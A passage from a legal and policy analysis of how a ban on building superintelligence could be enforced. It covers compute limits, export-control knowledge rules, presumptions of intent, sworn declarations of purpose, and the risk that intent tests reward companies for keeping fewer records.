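A fixed compute limit protects less as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's best guess was about tenfold, with a likely range of 2 to 50, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

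The difference matters for the draft because it changes how soon a developer could avoid monitoring. Suppose training a model takes 10^24 operations today. At the slowest of these three rates, a developer could train an equally capable one with 10^22 operations, and so without monitoring, a little over four years from now. At Epoch's rate this would be possible in two years, and at MIRI's in about 18 months.

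MIRI replies that the research restrictions would slow these gains and that the technical body could lower the limits. The body's head could lower them immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. MIRI still describes the limit as a gamble that 10^24 operations won't be enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. Relying on the research restrictions also makes the measurable compute limit depend on a rule that is much harder to verify.

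Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord warns that this could "derail" the use of training limits. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), Ruiloba Portilla found that it weakens them without making them useless. On one science test, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the results that models trained with ten times as many operations achieved with about 111,000. Letting models work longer also brought diminishing returns. But a developer could use the answers to train a better model of the same size, and Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for this already existed.

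### One path, and the innocent people on it

A more basic objection is that general progress and progress toward superintelligence are largely the same thing. Scher accepts this, and notes that more powerful AI is directly more dangerous, whereas nuclear power and nuclear weapons are easier to tell apart. The draft agreement would therefore stop most general progress. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. This answer is consistent, but it gives up on distinguishing developers who want superintelligence from those who only want better general models.

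The limits would catch some of the second group. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, and argue that even a 10 percent risk of extinction justifies the loss. They set the lower limit high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by mistake, and they would let people keep today's models. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller will probably think these concessions are too small.

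Experts surveyed for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about the role training compute should play. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls compute thresholds one of the best available ways to identify potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. This assessment supports the draft's monitoring rules more clearly than its outright ban.

A size limit that catches innocent developers is easier to defend than an assumption that they want superintelligence. Speeding laws also catch careful drivers, but they don't treat them as would-be killers. Because the drafters already consider an illegal training run dangerous enough, they could drop the assumption in Article II and let countries respond to the run itself.

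The technical body could also authorize exceptions, even above 10^24 operations, for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The example company would surely apply for one. Officials would then have to decide whether "general AI for science" described a safe application or a general model sold to scientists, and the company's memo would again be relevant to that decision.

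## Export controls: liability for knowing the end use

Governments already regulate companies that sell ordinary goods to customers with dangerous plans. They mainly do this by listing items that companies need a license to send to certain countries. But no list could include every pump or computer that might help somebody build a missile, so export laws also have catch-all controls, which require a license for an unlisted item if the exporter knows it is headed for a prohibited use. A manufacturer might sell a pump to a foreign dairy without a license but need one to sell the same pump to a nuclear weapons program.

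Liability under a superintelligence ban written this way would depend on what companies knew rather than what they wanted. The ban could also cover suppliers, such as a cloud company that rents out chips and doesn't care what its customers build with them.

### What an exporter has to know

Most American catch-all rules are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. They cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Some also restrict "support" from Americans, which can be a service contract or a job.

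Section 772.1 of the regulations, which Export Law Blog quotes, defines knowledge of a circumstance to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning the facts.

The export definition, unlike the Model Penal Code's rule on high probability, covers future events and contains no express exception for people who actually believe otherwise. A prosecutor would much prefer the export version because superintelligence is a future event.

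The regulations don't specify how high the probability must be. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard. These changes would have set the threshold just above 50 percent and covered exporters who missed what a sensible person would have noticed, but BIS kept the old wording.

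For a criminal conviction, the exporter must also have acted "willfully". Courts usually take this to mean that the accused knew the conduct was illegal, but need not have known which regulation it broke. Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* uses the same word for criminal penalties on AI exports to China, but names no mental state for civil ones. It would also forbid Americans to "intentionally" conduct AI research for Chinese institutions, or "knowingly" invest in certain Chinese AI companies.

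European law separates degrees of knowledge more clearly. This is how Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821, which covers unlisted goods with both civilian and military uses, compares with the American rules:

| What the exporter has | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from the government that the goods are or may be intended for a prohibited use | Needs a license | Needs a license |
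| Awareness that the goods are intended for such a use | Must tell the authorities, who decide whether it needs a license | Needs a license |
| Grounds for suspecting such a use | Needs a license only if the member state has chosen to require one | No separate rule, but the grounds may help prove awareness of a high probability |

The European duty to report would suit AI research better, because a company unsure what its work might lead to could ask officials instead of guessing.

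### Red flags

Customers seldom admit to a prohibited end use, so BIS's *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* explains how exporters should treat suspicious signs, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. An exporter can generally rely on what the customer says unless it sees such a sign. It must then ask questions, and must not "self-blind" by, for example, telling its sales staff to stop customers from discussing the end use. A signed statement from the customer doesn't protect an exporter that has reason to disbelieve it.

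In May 2025 BIS added 11 red flags for AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) quotes several, including a customer's refusal to disclose where its parent company is headquartered and a data center's inability to confirm that it has enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered. A supplier can check facts like these without knowing the customer's ambitions.

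A warning from outside the company can also count as evidence of knowledge. GW Thompson Law describes a case in which BIS concluded that Unisol, a camera seller, knew its sale was illegal because another company had told it so. The law firm asks whether a warning is enough if the recipient may never have read it. The same objection would apply to the example company's memo, which may also have gone unread.

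### Letters from the government

BIS can also warn a company directly by telling it, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export needs a license. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China. A company that receives one needs a license even if it disagrees that there is any danger, and it can hardly claim later that it didn't know.

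On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could access the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a rule about the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considers it unprecedented to use that rule for a worldwide restriction.

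The letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the administration believed that someone had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards, while Anthropic said the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The department withdrew the controls at the end of June, citing a new evaluation of the risks (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

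A government letter therefore creates a clear legal duty, but it is poor evidence that the danger is real. If a company were tried for ignoring the letter, the court would need to know only that the company received it and carried on. The letter should count for much less in a trial for knowingly building superintelligence, because it would prove only that the company knew what the government thought.

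### The rules for AI chips

In May 2025, BIS also warned a whole industry that certain advanced Chinese chips had probably been made in breach of American rules, and that there was a "high probability" that their production had needed a license. After that, a data center using the chips would struggle to argue that it was unaware of this probability.

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the same day, applied the catch-all rules to AI training. A company may need a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a cloud provider will use them to train models for Chinese companies and that the models will serve weapons programs or military intelligence. The statement also covers Americans who support such training. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, thinks the statement puts cloud providers on notice and may let BIS attribute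 knowledge to them in some cases.

An exporter can often find out who a model is for, but rarely what the customer will do with it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, largely removes the need to know the customer's purpose. It requires a license if the exporter knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume, which works out at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data center that later starts serving such customers also needs a license.

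The 2025 statement probably still matters below that threshold, because the catch-all rules it interprets don't depend on the new rule. But for large amounts of computing, suppliers now have to know who is using the chips and how many, and the government no longer asks them to know what a model is for.

A case involving chip-design software rather than AI models shows how prosecutors prove that a company knew who its customer was. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, a California company, agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Between 2015 and 2021, its Chinese subsidiary had sold design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, using an alias for the university. The United States had restricted sales to the university because it believed that its supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. According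 to the Justice Department, the subsidiary's head of sales had told colleagues to use the alias when writing in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters.

Instructions like that leave little doubt about what the sales staff knew. Prosecutors also didn't have to prove what the university would design with the tools, because the law already restricted sales to that customer.

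### A catch-all rule for AI research

A ban could make it an offense to supply computing, data or money, or to continue one's own research, knowing that the work would lead to superintelligence. "Knowledge" would have the same meaning as in export control law, and a regulator could issue warning letters. The US bill already forbids funding a system with a banned trait, but this rule would apply before any such system existed.

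The regulator would have to publish red flags for each kind of company. These are invented examples:

| Who must notice it | Red flag | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | A chemistry-software company rents 20 times as many chips as before and asks the provider to keep no usage records | It is training a larger chemistry model and fears leaks to competitors |
| Data supplier | A customer orders detailed recordings of AI researchers at work | It sells a coding assistant |
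| Investor | The business plan makes money only if AI replaces the company's researchers | The founders exaggerated to raise money |
| Developer | Its model designs a better successor in a test | The test was much easier than real research |

A red flag would require the company to ask questions, and perhaps to report the answers. As with exports, it would not be an offense in itself.

### The example company and its cloud provider

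Suppose the example company rents its chips. Its provider can see how many chips the company uses, and probably whether it is training models or running finished ones, but can't see the memo. A large order from a customer that openly trains large models isn't suspicious, so at first the provider probably knows nothing that would make it liable.

That could change if one of the provider's engineers, while repairing the system, came across a plan to hand all the company's research over to AI. The provider would then have to ask about it. If the company said it only wanted cheaper experiments, the provider would have no good way to check. Under a European-style rule, the provider could report the plan and let officials decide. Under an American-style rule, it would have to decide for itself, and cutting off the company would be safer than risking prosecution.

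Suppliers already seem to behave this way. In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company they suspected of export violations, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list (U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice, *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice*, 2026). The investigation was still going on in November 2026. Nvidia may have had other reasons, but a supplier with many customers has little to gain from defending one that is under suspicion.

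A letter to the provider could therefore shut down the example company before anyone proved anything about its aims. The company would need a right to see the reasons and to appeal, even though the letter was not addressed to it. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, had to go to court to challenge the June letter.

The word "superintelligence" would be a weak red flag. An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official American usage, and BIS (2026) now calls ordinary AI chips "super intelligence (SI) chips". If the example company's memo dates from after that order, its author may have been using the government's name for AI.

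### Knowing someone else's plans and one's own future

To be liable, an exporter has to know what the customer plans to do with the goods. That plan exists on the day of the sale, even if the customer hides it, and investigators can check later whether the exporter's belief was right. A developer under this rule would have to know what its own research will produce, which no document records.

Proving what suppliers knew would raise part of the same problem. If the example company hasn't decided whether to build superintelligence, its cloud provider can't know that it intends to. The provider could be liable only for knowing where the work was likely to lead, which it understands less well than the company does.

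"High probability" is also hard to apply when experts disagree. Suppose the example company's chief scientist thinks the automation project is 70 percent likely to produce superintelligence, and the chief executive thinks 5 percent. Both have seen the same results, but only the scientist is aware of a high probability. The regulations don't settle whether the scientist's knowledge counts as the company's, as Export Law Blog points out.

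Whether a developer meets the knowledge test also depends on how many training runs are counted. If each run had a 3 percent chance of producing superintelligence, no single run would meet the test, but the chance that at least one of 40 independent runs would produce it is about 70 percent. The law would have to specify whether the test applies to the next run or to the whole program.

The leading American case on willful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied almost everything except its appearance. It chose a fryer sold in Hong Kong, which carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's.

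In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court held that a company is liable for inducing patent infringement only if it knew of the infringement, but that willful blindness counts as knowledge. To be willfully blind, the accused must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. Ignoring a known risk isn't enough. This test is harder to meet than the export definition, which treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge even if the person did nothing to avoid learning the fact. *Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law.

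Pentalpha could have learned about the patent by telling its lawyer the truth. A developer can likewise avoid learning what this year's model does, but it can't avoid learning whether next year's model will be superintelligent, because nobody knows that yet. Suppose the example company's chief executive believed that the newest model could probably run AI research by itself, and canceled the test to avoid a written result. The executive would be willfully blind to the model's present abilities. Skipping the test to save money would not be willful blindness, though it might be reckless.

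The cloud provider is a harder case. Many customers want a provider that can't inspect their work, to protect trade secrets or medical records. A provider that offers this to everyone probably isn't avoiding any particular fact. One that turned off its monitoring for the example company the day after its engineer found the plan would look much more like Pentalpha.

A catch-all rule would therefore work better if it were based on what a customer is doing now, such as using AI to run AI research. The provider could ask the example company whether it does this, and an inspector could check the answer. But the rule would then cover every company that automates its AI research to save money, and the provider would have to treat all of them as suspects.

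## Presumptions and sworn declarations for large training runs

Under a catch-all rule, a prosecutor still has to prove what a supplier or developer knew. A legislature could make such cases easier to prove with a rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats one fact as proved once another is shown, unless the accused disproves it. It could, for example, have courts presume that anyone who trains a model above a certain size is trying to build superintelligence. Or it could require developers to swear to their purpose before a large run, so that a prosecutor could charge those who lied.

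### The presumption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already contains a presumption about large training runs. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against cyberattack.

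The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate how much computing they will use before the main run starts, so a notice may arrive before the model exists. The notice should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

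In the same notice, the provider can argue that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores, and the Commission decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The provider can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks. Making these arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts them, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or if it turns out that the information was misleading.

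The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December, neither the Commission nor any developer appeared to have announced the result of a rebuttal. A leading developer has little reason to attempt one, since it would have to argue that its newest large model isn't among the best.

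The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended other parts of the AI Act, did not change the threshold or the rebuttal procedure. The Commission itself can change the threshold, and Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported in February that the Commission had tentatively scheduled a revision for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a revision, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. As more models pass it, it makes less sense to presume that each is among the most advanced.

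This presumption is about what a model can do, not what its developer intends. A provider that fails to rebut it has to do more testing and reporting, but is not presumed guilty of a crime.

### When a presumption helps to convict

American courts are much stricter about presumptions in criminal trials. In 1965 customs officers in Laredo, Texas, found marijuana in the car of the psychologist Timothy Leary. Federal law made it a crime to transport marijuana knowing it had been illegally imported, and let a jury infer that knowledge from possession alone unless the defendant explained the possession to the jury's satisfaction.

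In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court struck down a presumption that people who possessed marijuana knew it came from abroad. The Court required "substantial assurance" that the presumed fact is more likely than not to follow from the proved one. Most marijuana in the country did come from abroad, but the Court could not conclude that most people who possessed it knew theirs did.

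Ten years later, in *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen*, the Court upheld the use of a New York rule that treats a gun in a car as evidence that everyone in the car possesses it. Police had stopped a car with four people in it and seen two large handguns in a 16-year-old girl's open handbag. The jury was free to reject the inference and had other evidence to consider, so *Leary*'s more-likely-than-not test was enough. If jurors must accept a presumption and the prosecution relies on nothing else, the proved fact has to establish the presumed one beyond a reasonable doubt.

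Two weeks after *Allen*, the Court ruled on a presumption of intent in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied that he had done so purposely or knowingly. The trial judge told jurors that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". The Court unanimously held this instruction unconstitutional because jurors might have thought that they had to find intent or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), it rejected a similar instruction even though the trial judge had added that the presumption could be rebutted.

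### Raising evidence and proving innocence

A rule can place either an evidential or a legal burden on the accused. An evidential burden requires only enough evidence to make the point a real issue, after which the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A legal burden requires the accused to prove the point on the balance of probabilities. Suppose jurors think it 60 percent likely that a developer intended to build superintelligence. If the developer had only an evidential burden and met it, they must acquit, because they have a reasonable doubt. If the developer had a legal burden, they must convict, because it hasn't shown that its innocence is more likely than not.

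The European Court of Human Rights accepts some presumptions of guilt. Amosi Salabiaku collected a trunk containing 10 kilograms of cannabis at a Paris airport. He said he had been expecting a parcel of African food. French customs law presumed that anyone in possession of smuggled goods was guilty of smuggling them. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the court found no violation, because the French judges had weighed the evidence and could have acquitted him if his mistake had been unavoidable. It held that states must keep presumptions "within reasonable limits", taking account of what is at stake for the accused and of the rights of the defense.

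British judges have applied this by asking which burden a statute imposes. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught with two kilograms of cocaine in a bag said he hadn't known it held drugs. The statute required him to "prove" this. Most of the Law Lords thought that a legal burden would be disproportionate for an offense with a possible life sentence, and that the Human Rights Act allowed them to read "prove" as imposing only an evidential burden. Lambert still lost, because his trial was before the Act came into force.

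The Lords decided two cases together in *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004). In the first, a man found in charge of his car while over the alcohol limit could avoid conviction by proving that he had not been likely to drive. The Lords let this legal burden stand. His plans were the best guide to whether he was likely to drive, and he knew them better than anyone. In the second, about membership of a banned terrorist organization, the majority reduced the burden to an evidential one, partly because the accused might find it very hard to prove his innocence and faced up to ten years in prison.

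### Presuming an aim from a large run

Suppose a ban presumed that anyone who used more than 10^25 operations on a model was aiming at superintelligence, much as MIRI's draft agreement does for runs that break its limits. The table shows how courts would probably treat different versions of this rule:

| Version of the rule | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| The jury may infer the aim from the run | Valid if the aim is more likely than not on all the evidence | Probably valid |
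| The jury must find the aim unless the developer produces some evidence against it | Doubtful, unless very little evidence is enough | Probably valid |
| The jury must find the aim unless the developer disproves it | Invalid | Courts would probably reduce it to the version above |
| A regulator presumes the aim when deciding on a license | Probably valid if the link is rational and the developer can respond | Probably valid on the same conditions |

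The first version could still fail in America if the prosecution had little other evidence. In the invented example of 1,000 developers, about 27 percent of those with a large run were seeking superintelligence, which is well short of *Leary*'s test. If the rule also required that most of the developer's computing went to automating AI research, the figure rose to 79 percent, which passes *Leary*'s test but isn't proof beyond reasonable doubt.

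*Sheldrake* gives British prosecutors an argument for a legal burden, since a developer knows its own plans better than anyone. But a life sentence makes the case more like *Lambert*. If the burden were only evidential, the example company could meet it by having its chief scientist testify that the run was for a chemistry model. The prosecution would then have to prove the aim as if the presumption didn't exist. The presumption would therefore work mainly against developers who offered no explanation.

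A legislature that finds this too weak could drop the presumption and punish the unlicensed run itself.

### The presumption of risk in the UK bill

Clause 8(2) of ControlAI's draft of the British bill presumes a substantial risk when a precursor skill materially improves, but it doesn't presume that the developer aimed to build superintelligence. The clause doesn't mention contrary evidence, although the rule on missed precautions does, so a judge could conclude that no evidence can rebut the presumption of risk.

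That reading would be hard to reconcile with *Salabiaku*, because a person facing life imprisonment could not contest a central part of the charge. A British court would more likely use the Human Rights Act to let the developer raise evidence against the risk, and the prosecution would then have to prove that the risk existed.

Some developers would have very good evidence against the presumption. Clause 13 counts an improvement as material if an expert would consider it a "meaningful increase" in the skill. If the same test applied to clause 8, a small model that improved from useless to bad at hacking would trigger the presumption, even though it was nowhere near superintelligence. The drafters could avoid this by presuming a risk only when a model's skill reached a specified level, and by stating that the developer may produce evidence against the presumption.

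### A sworn declaration of purpose

Prosecutors could charge someone for a false declaration as well as for seeking superintelligence. The US false-statements law (18 U.S.C. § 1001) punishes anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government, usually with up to five years in prison. The statement need not be under oath. It is material if it could influence an agency's decision, even if it did not.

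Export controls and arms control offer models for the declaration form. On a standard American export form, the foreign buyer states the specific end use of the goods and promises to report promptly any change in the facts or its intentions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare each year what certain plants made, for what purposes, and what they expect the plants to do the next year. For one group of chemicals, states must declare any additional activity at least five days before it begins. Inspectors can then check the plants against these declarations.

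A declaration for a large training run might have four parts:

| Part | What the developer would state | When it would have to update the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The products and uses the model is for, and any plan to use it for AI research | Before acting on a new plan |
| Capability targets | The tests it wants the model to pass, the scores it wants and any bonuses for reaching them | Within five days of changing a target |
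| Stopping rules | The results that would end the run, and who decides | Before changing a rule |
| Size | The expected number of operations | As soon as it expects to exceed the estimate by a fifth |

The chief executive and the head of research should both sign the declaration, after making reasonable inquiries among staff. If only the chief executive signed, the company could keep them ignorant of the researchers' plans. Two senior signatures would also reduce the dispute over whose intentions count as the company's.

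A declaration would be false if the signers knew when they signed that a statement was untrue, or that they had left out a plan the form asked about. It would not become false because the model missed its targets or the company later changed its plans. The example company's memo would therefore be strong evidence of a lie if the head of research wrote it a week before signing, but it would not show that the declaration was false if a junior engineer wrote it and neither signer knew of it.

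### Why a lie can be easier to prove than an aim

How much a sworn declaration helps the prosecutor depends on the questions in it. If the only question were "Are you trying to build superintelligence?", the prosecutor would have to prove that the answer "No" was false, and so would still have to prove that the developer was trying to build it.

The other answers are easier to check. Suppose the example company declares that its next model is for chemists and that it doesn't plan to use it for AI research. But under its roadmap, which both signers approved a month earlier, the model goes to the automation team on the day training ends. The prosecutor could prove the lie by comparing the two documents, without evidence about superintelligence or an expert to define it.

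The lie could also be evidence for the more serious charge of seeking superintelligence, but it would not prove that charge by itself, because the company may have hidden the plan from competitors or from a regulator it expected to be slow. A conviction for the false statement should therefore carry only the penalty for lying.

### What cloud providers would record

ControlAI's draft bill does not require a sworn declaration, but clause 12 would require some of the same information from companies that supply computing power. The Home Secretary could designate these companies as regulated providers, giving priority to the largest. A regulated provider would have to keep a register of its customers, how much computing each received and for what purpose, "so far as is known to the provider". It would also have to report regularly on its total capacity and its largest customers' shares of that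 capacity. Every provider, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was using its computing for an offense under the bill, and the government would publish guidance on grounds for suspicion.

The words "so far as is known" are fair to providers, but they don't require anyone to ask. A provider can leave the column nearly blank by not asking, while asking may turn up something it has to report. Clause 19 sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for giving false information "under section 12" with intent to conceal something relevant. But clause 12 places its duties on providers, so a customer who lied to its provider could argue that it had given no information under the clause. A developer that owns its chips might not appear in any register, because it doesn't make them available to anyone else.

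A sworn declaration would fill these gaps if every developer had to file one and give its cloud provider a copy. Inspectors could then use the register to help check the declaration. If the example company declared a run of 10^25 operations and its provider recorded enough computing for ten times that, the company would have to explain the difference.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing and test results.

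### Boilerplate, self-incrimination and changes of plan

Lawyers would try to fill the form with phrases that could never be false, such as "to develop beneficial general AI for science". A regulator can reject such an answer and withhold permission for the run until it gets a list of uses and test scores. The questions must also be exact. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a film producer was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and answered that his company had once had one. The answer was true but hid the fact that he had also held one himself. The Supreme Court reversed his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have asked again.

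A company could also list every use it could think of, including automated research "if appropriate". That would protect it from a charge of lying, but the regulator could refuse permission because of what the company listed. Under either 2026 bill, the list might also be evidence of an offense.

One objection is that the form would force people to confess. Leary won on this ground too. A federal tax law required people who acquired marijuana to identify themselves on a form, which would have exposed them to prosecution under state law. The Court held that the right against self-incrimination was a complete defense to the charge of not complying.

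Companies can't invoke the right against self-incrimination. The people who sign for them can use it to refuse to answer, but it doesn't allow them to lie. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), a union officer convicted of falsely swearing that he had no ties to the Communist Party argued that the government had no right to demand the statement. The Supreme Court replied that the legal system provides ways to challenge the government's questions, and that "lying is not one of them".

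The Court has also been more tolerant of reporting duties that fall on a broad, mostly law-abiding group. In *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a law requiring drivers involved in accidents to stop and give their names. A declaration would resemble the duty in *Byers* if most large runs were legal, and Leary's tax form if nearly all were criminal. Drafters could reduce the self-incrimination problem by making the declaration part of an application for permission to train, since anyone who could not truthfully sign would be free not to apply.

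Plans also change for innocent reasons. The example company might declare a model for chemists, find halfway through training that it is very good at designing AI experiments, and decide to use it for that. The declaration was true when the company signed it, so a charge of lying should fail. A duty to update the declaration makes failing to report the change a separate offense, which is easy to prove if the form sets a deadline.

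A deadline that starts with a decision wouldn't cover a company that gradually automates its research without ever deciding to. The duty should therefore also apply when a model passes a declared score, whatever the managers intend. Developers will report such results more readily if doing so doesn't expose them to prosecution. Clause 23 of the British draft would require the government to create a self-reporting scheme for "accidental or unintended" results, open to those who had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offense. A developer that reported late, after the automation team had used the model for six months, would have a much weaker claim to that protection.

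## Whether intent tests punish candor

Suppose the example company and a competitor are both trying to build superintelligence. They have the same chips, the same kind of automation team and the same plans, but nobody at the competitor has ever written the word "superintelligence". Under a ban that requires proof of purpose, a prosecutor might convict the example company because of its memo and have no case against the competitor. An opponent of intent tests can object that this is unfair, and that the public would know less about what developers are building because developers would learn to say and write less about it.

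The unfairness of punishing candor is easy to overstate. Courts convict burglars who confess more often than burglars who don't, and few people think this wrongs the ones who confess. It is more troubling that an innocent lab whose engineers speculate freely would also run a greater risk of conviction than one whose engineers keep quiet. Intent tests can also cause a serious loss of information, a problem that both patent and antitrust law have had to deal with.

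### Why companies told engineers not to read patents

An American court can award up to three times the ordinary damages for patent infringement, but generally does so only if the infringement was willful. Someone who has never heard of a patent can't willfully infringe it. This gave companies a reason to keep their engineers from reading patents, although governments publish patents partly to spread technical knowledge. The law professor Mark Lemley reported in *Ignoring Patents* (2008) that companies and their lawyers were telling engineers not to read them. *To Promote Innovation*, a 2003 report by the Federal Trade Commission, described testimony from people who avoided reading competitors' patents for fear of triple damages.

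Surveys suggest that the effect is real but limited. When Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson surveyed intellectual property managers in 2003, about two-thirds said their company did not always search for patents before starting research. But companies may skip searches just to save money. In *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012), Lisa Larrimore Ouellette found that 64 percent of the nanotechnology researchers she surveyed had read patents. Of those who read them for scientific reasons, 60 percent had found useful technical information.

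The Supreme Court made knowledge of a patent more important in *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016). Halo wrote to Pulse in 2002, offering to license its patents on electronic components. A Pulse engineer concluded that the patents were invalid, and Pulse kept selling its products. Lower courts then used a test that let a company avoid extra damages by presenting a reasonable defense at trial, even if it had never thought of that defense while infringing. The Supreme Court rejected this test and told judges to look at what the infringer knew at the time.

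*Halo* therefore gave companies another reason not to read each other's patents. Justice Breyer tried to limit this effect in a separate opinion, writing that merely knowing about a patent does not justify extra damages. In 2019 a federal judge in Texas also let a case against the phone maker HTC proceed on the theory that a policy of not reading other companies' patents could be willful blindness. Other judges have been less receptive to that theory.

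AI developers would face the same incentive under a ban that required knowledge or recklessness, because a lab that never tests its models for hacking has no test results for a prosecutor to find. ControlAI's draft of the British bill reduces this incentive, since a developer can be reckless by failing to consider a risk. The draft also counts a failure to act on warnings and test results against the developer, so a lab that tests its model, finds a problem and stops is better off than one that carries on. The American bill would do less to discourage deliberate ignorance if courts read recklessness to require awareness of the risk.

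### Google's deleted chats

A ban that requires proof of purpose instead gives companies an incentive to leave no record of their goals. A company can avoid learning what its model can do, but it will still know what it is trying to build.

Three federal judges have criticized Google for how it handled such records. For years, many of its employees' chats disappeared after 24 hours unless somebody chose to keep them, and Google left that choice to individual employees even when it had a legal duty to preserve evidence. The judges reached similar findings with very different consequences:

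| Case | What the judge found | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Games' case over Google's app store (Judge Donato, 2023) | Google failed to take reasonable steps to preserve chats, and meant to keep them out of the lawsuit | Google had to pay some of the other side's legal fees, and jurors could infer that the lost chats would have hurt it |
| The government's search case (Judge Mehta, 2024) | Google had trained its employees not to create damaging evidence | No penalty, but a warning that Google might be less lucky next time |
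| The government's advertising technology case (Judge Brinkema, 2025) | Google had disregarded its duty to preserve evidence and misused legal privilege | No penalty, though the judge thought the conduct might well deserve one |

Google lost all three cases despite the missing chats. But in the two government cases, the judges saw no need to punish the deletions because the surviving evidence was enough. That gives other companies little reason to keep their records, since deleting them may prevent a case from being proved and brings no extra penalty if it is proved anyway. Antitrust judges can also rely on market shares and contracts. A prosecutor who had to prove that a lab wanted superintelligence would have less evidence like this, so each missing document would matter more.

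Mehta also described training that told employees to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance". Such training is harder to condemn than deleting records after the duty to keep them has begun, because it can have a legitimate purpose. A company may reasonably ask its staff not to call a product launch a war, because a jury could misunderstand the metaphor, as the jury probably misunderstood the egg producer's treasurer. A law that punished careful wording would discourage accuracy as well as evasion.

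### A lawsuit over slowing down

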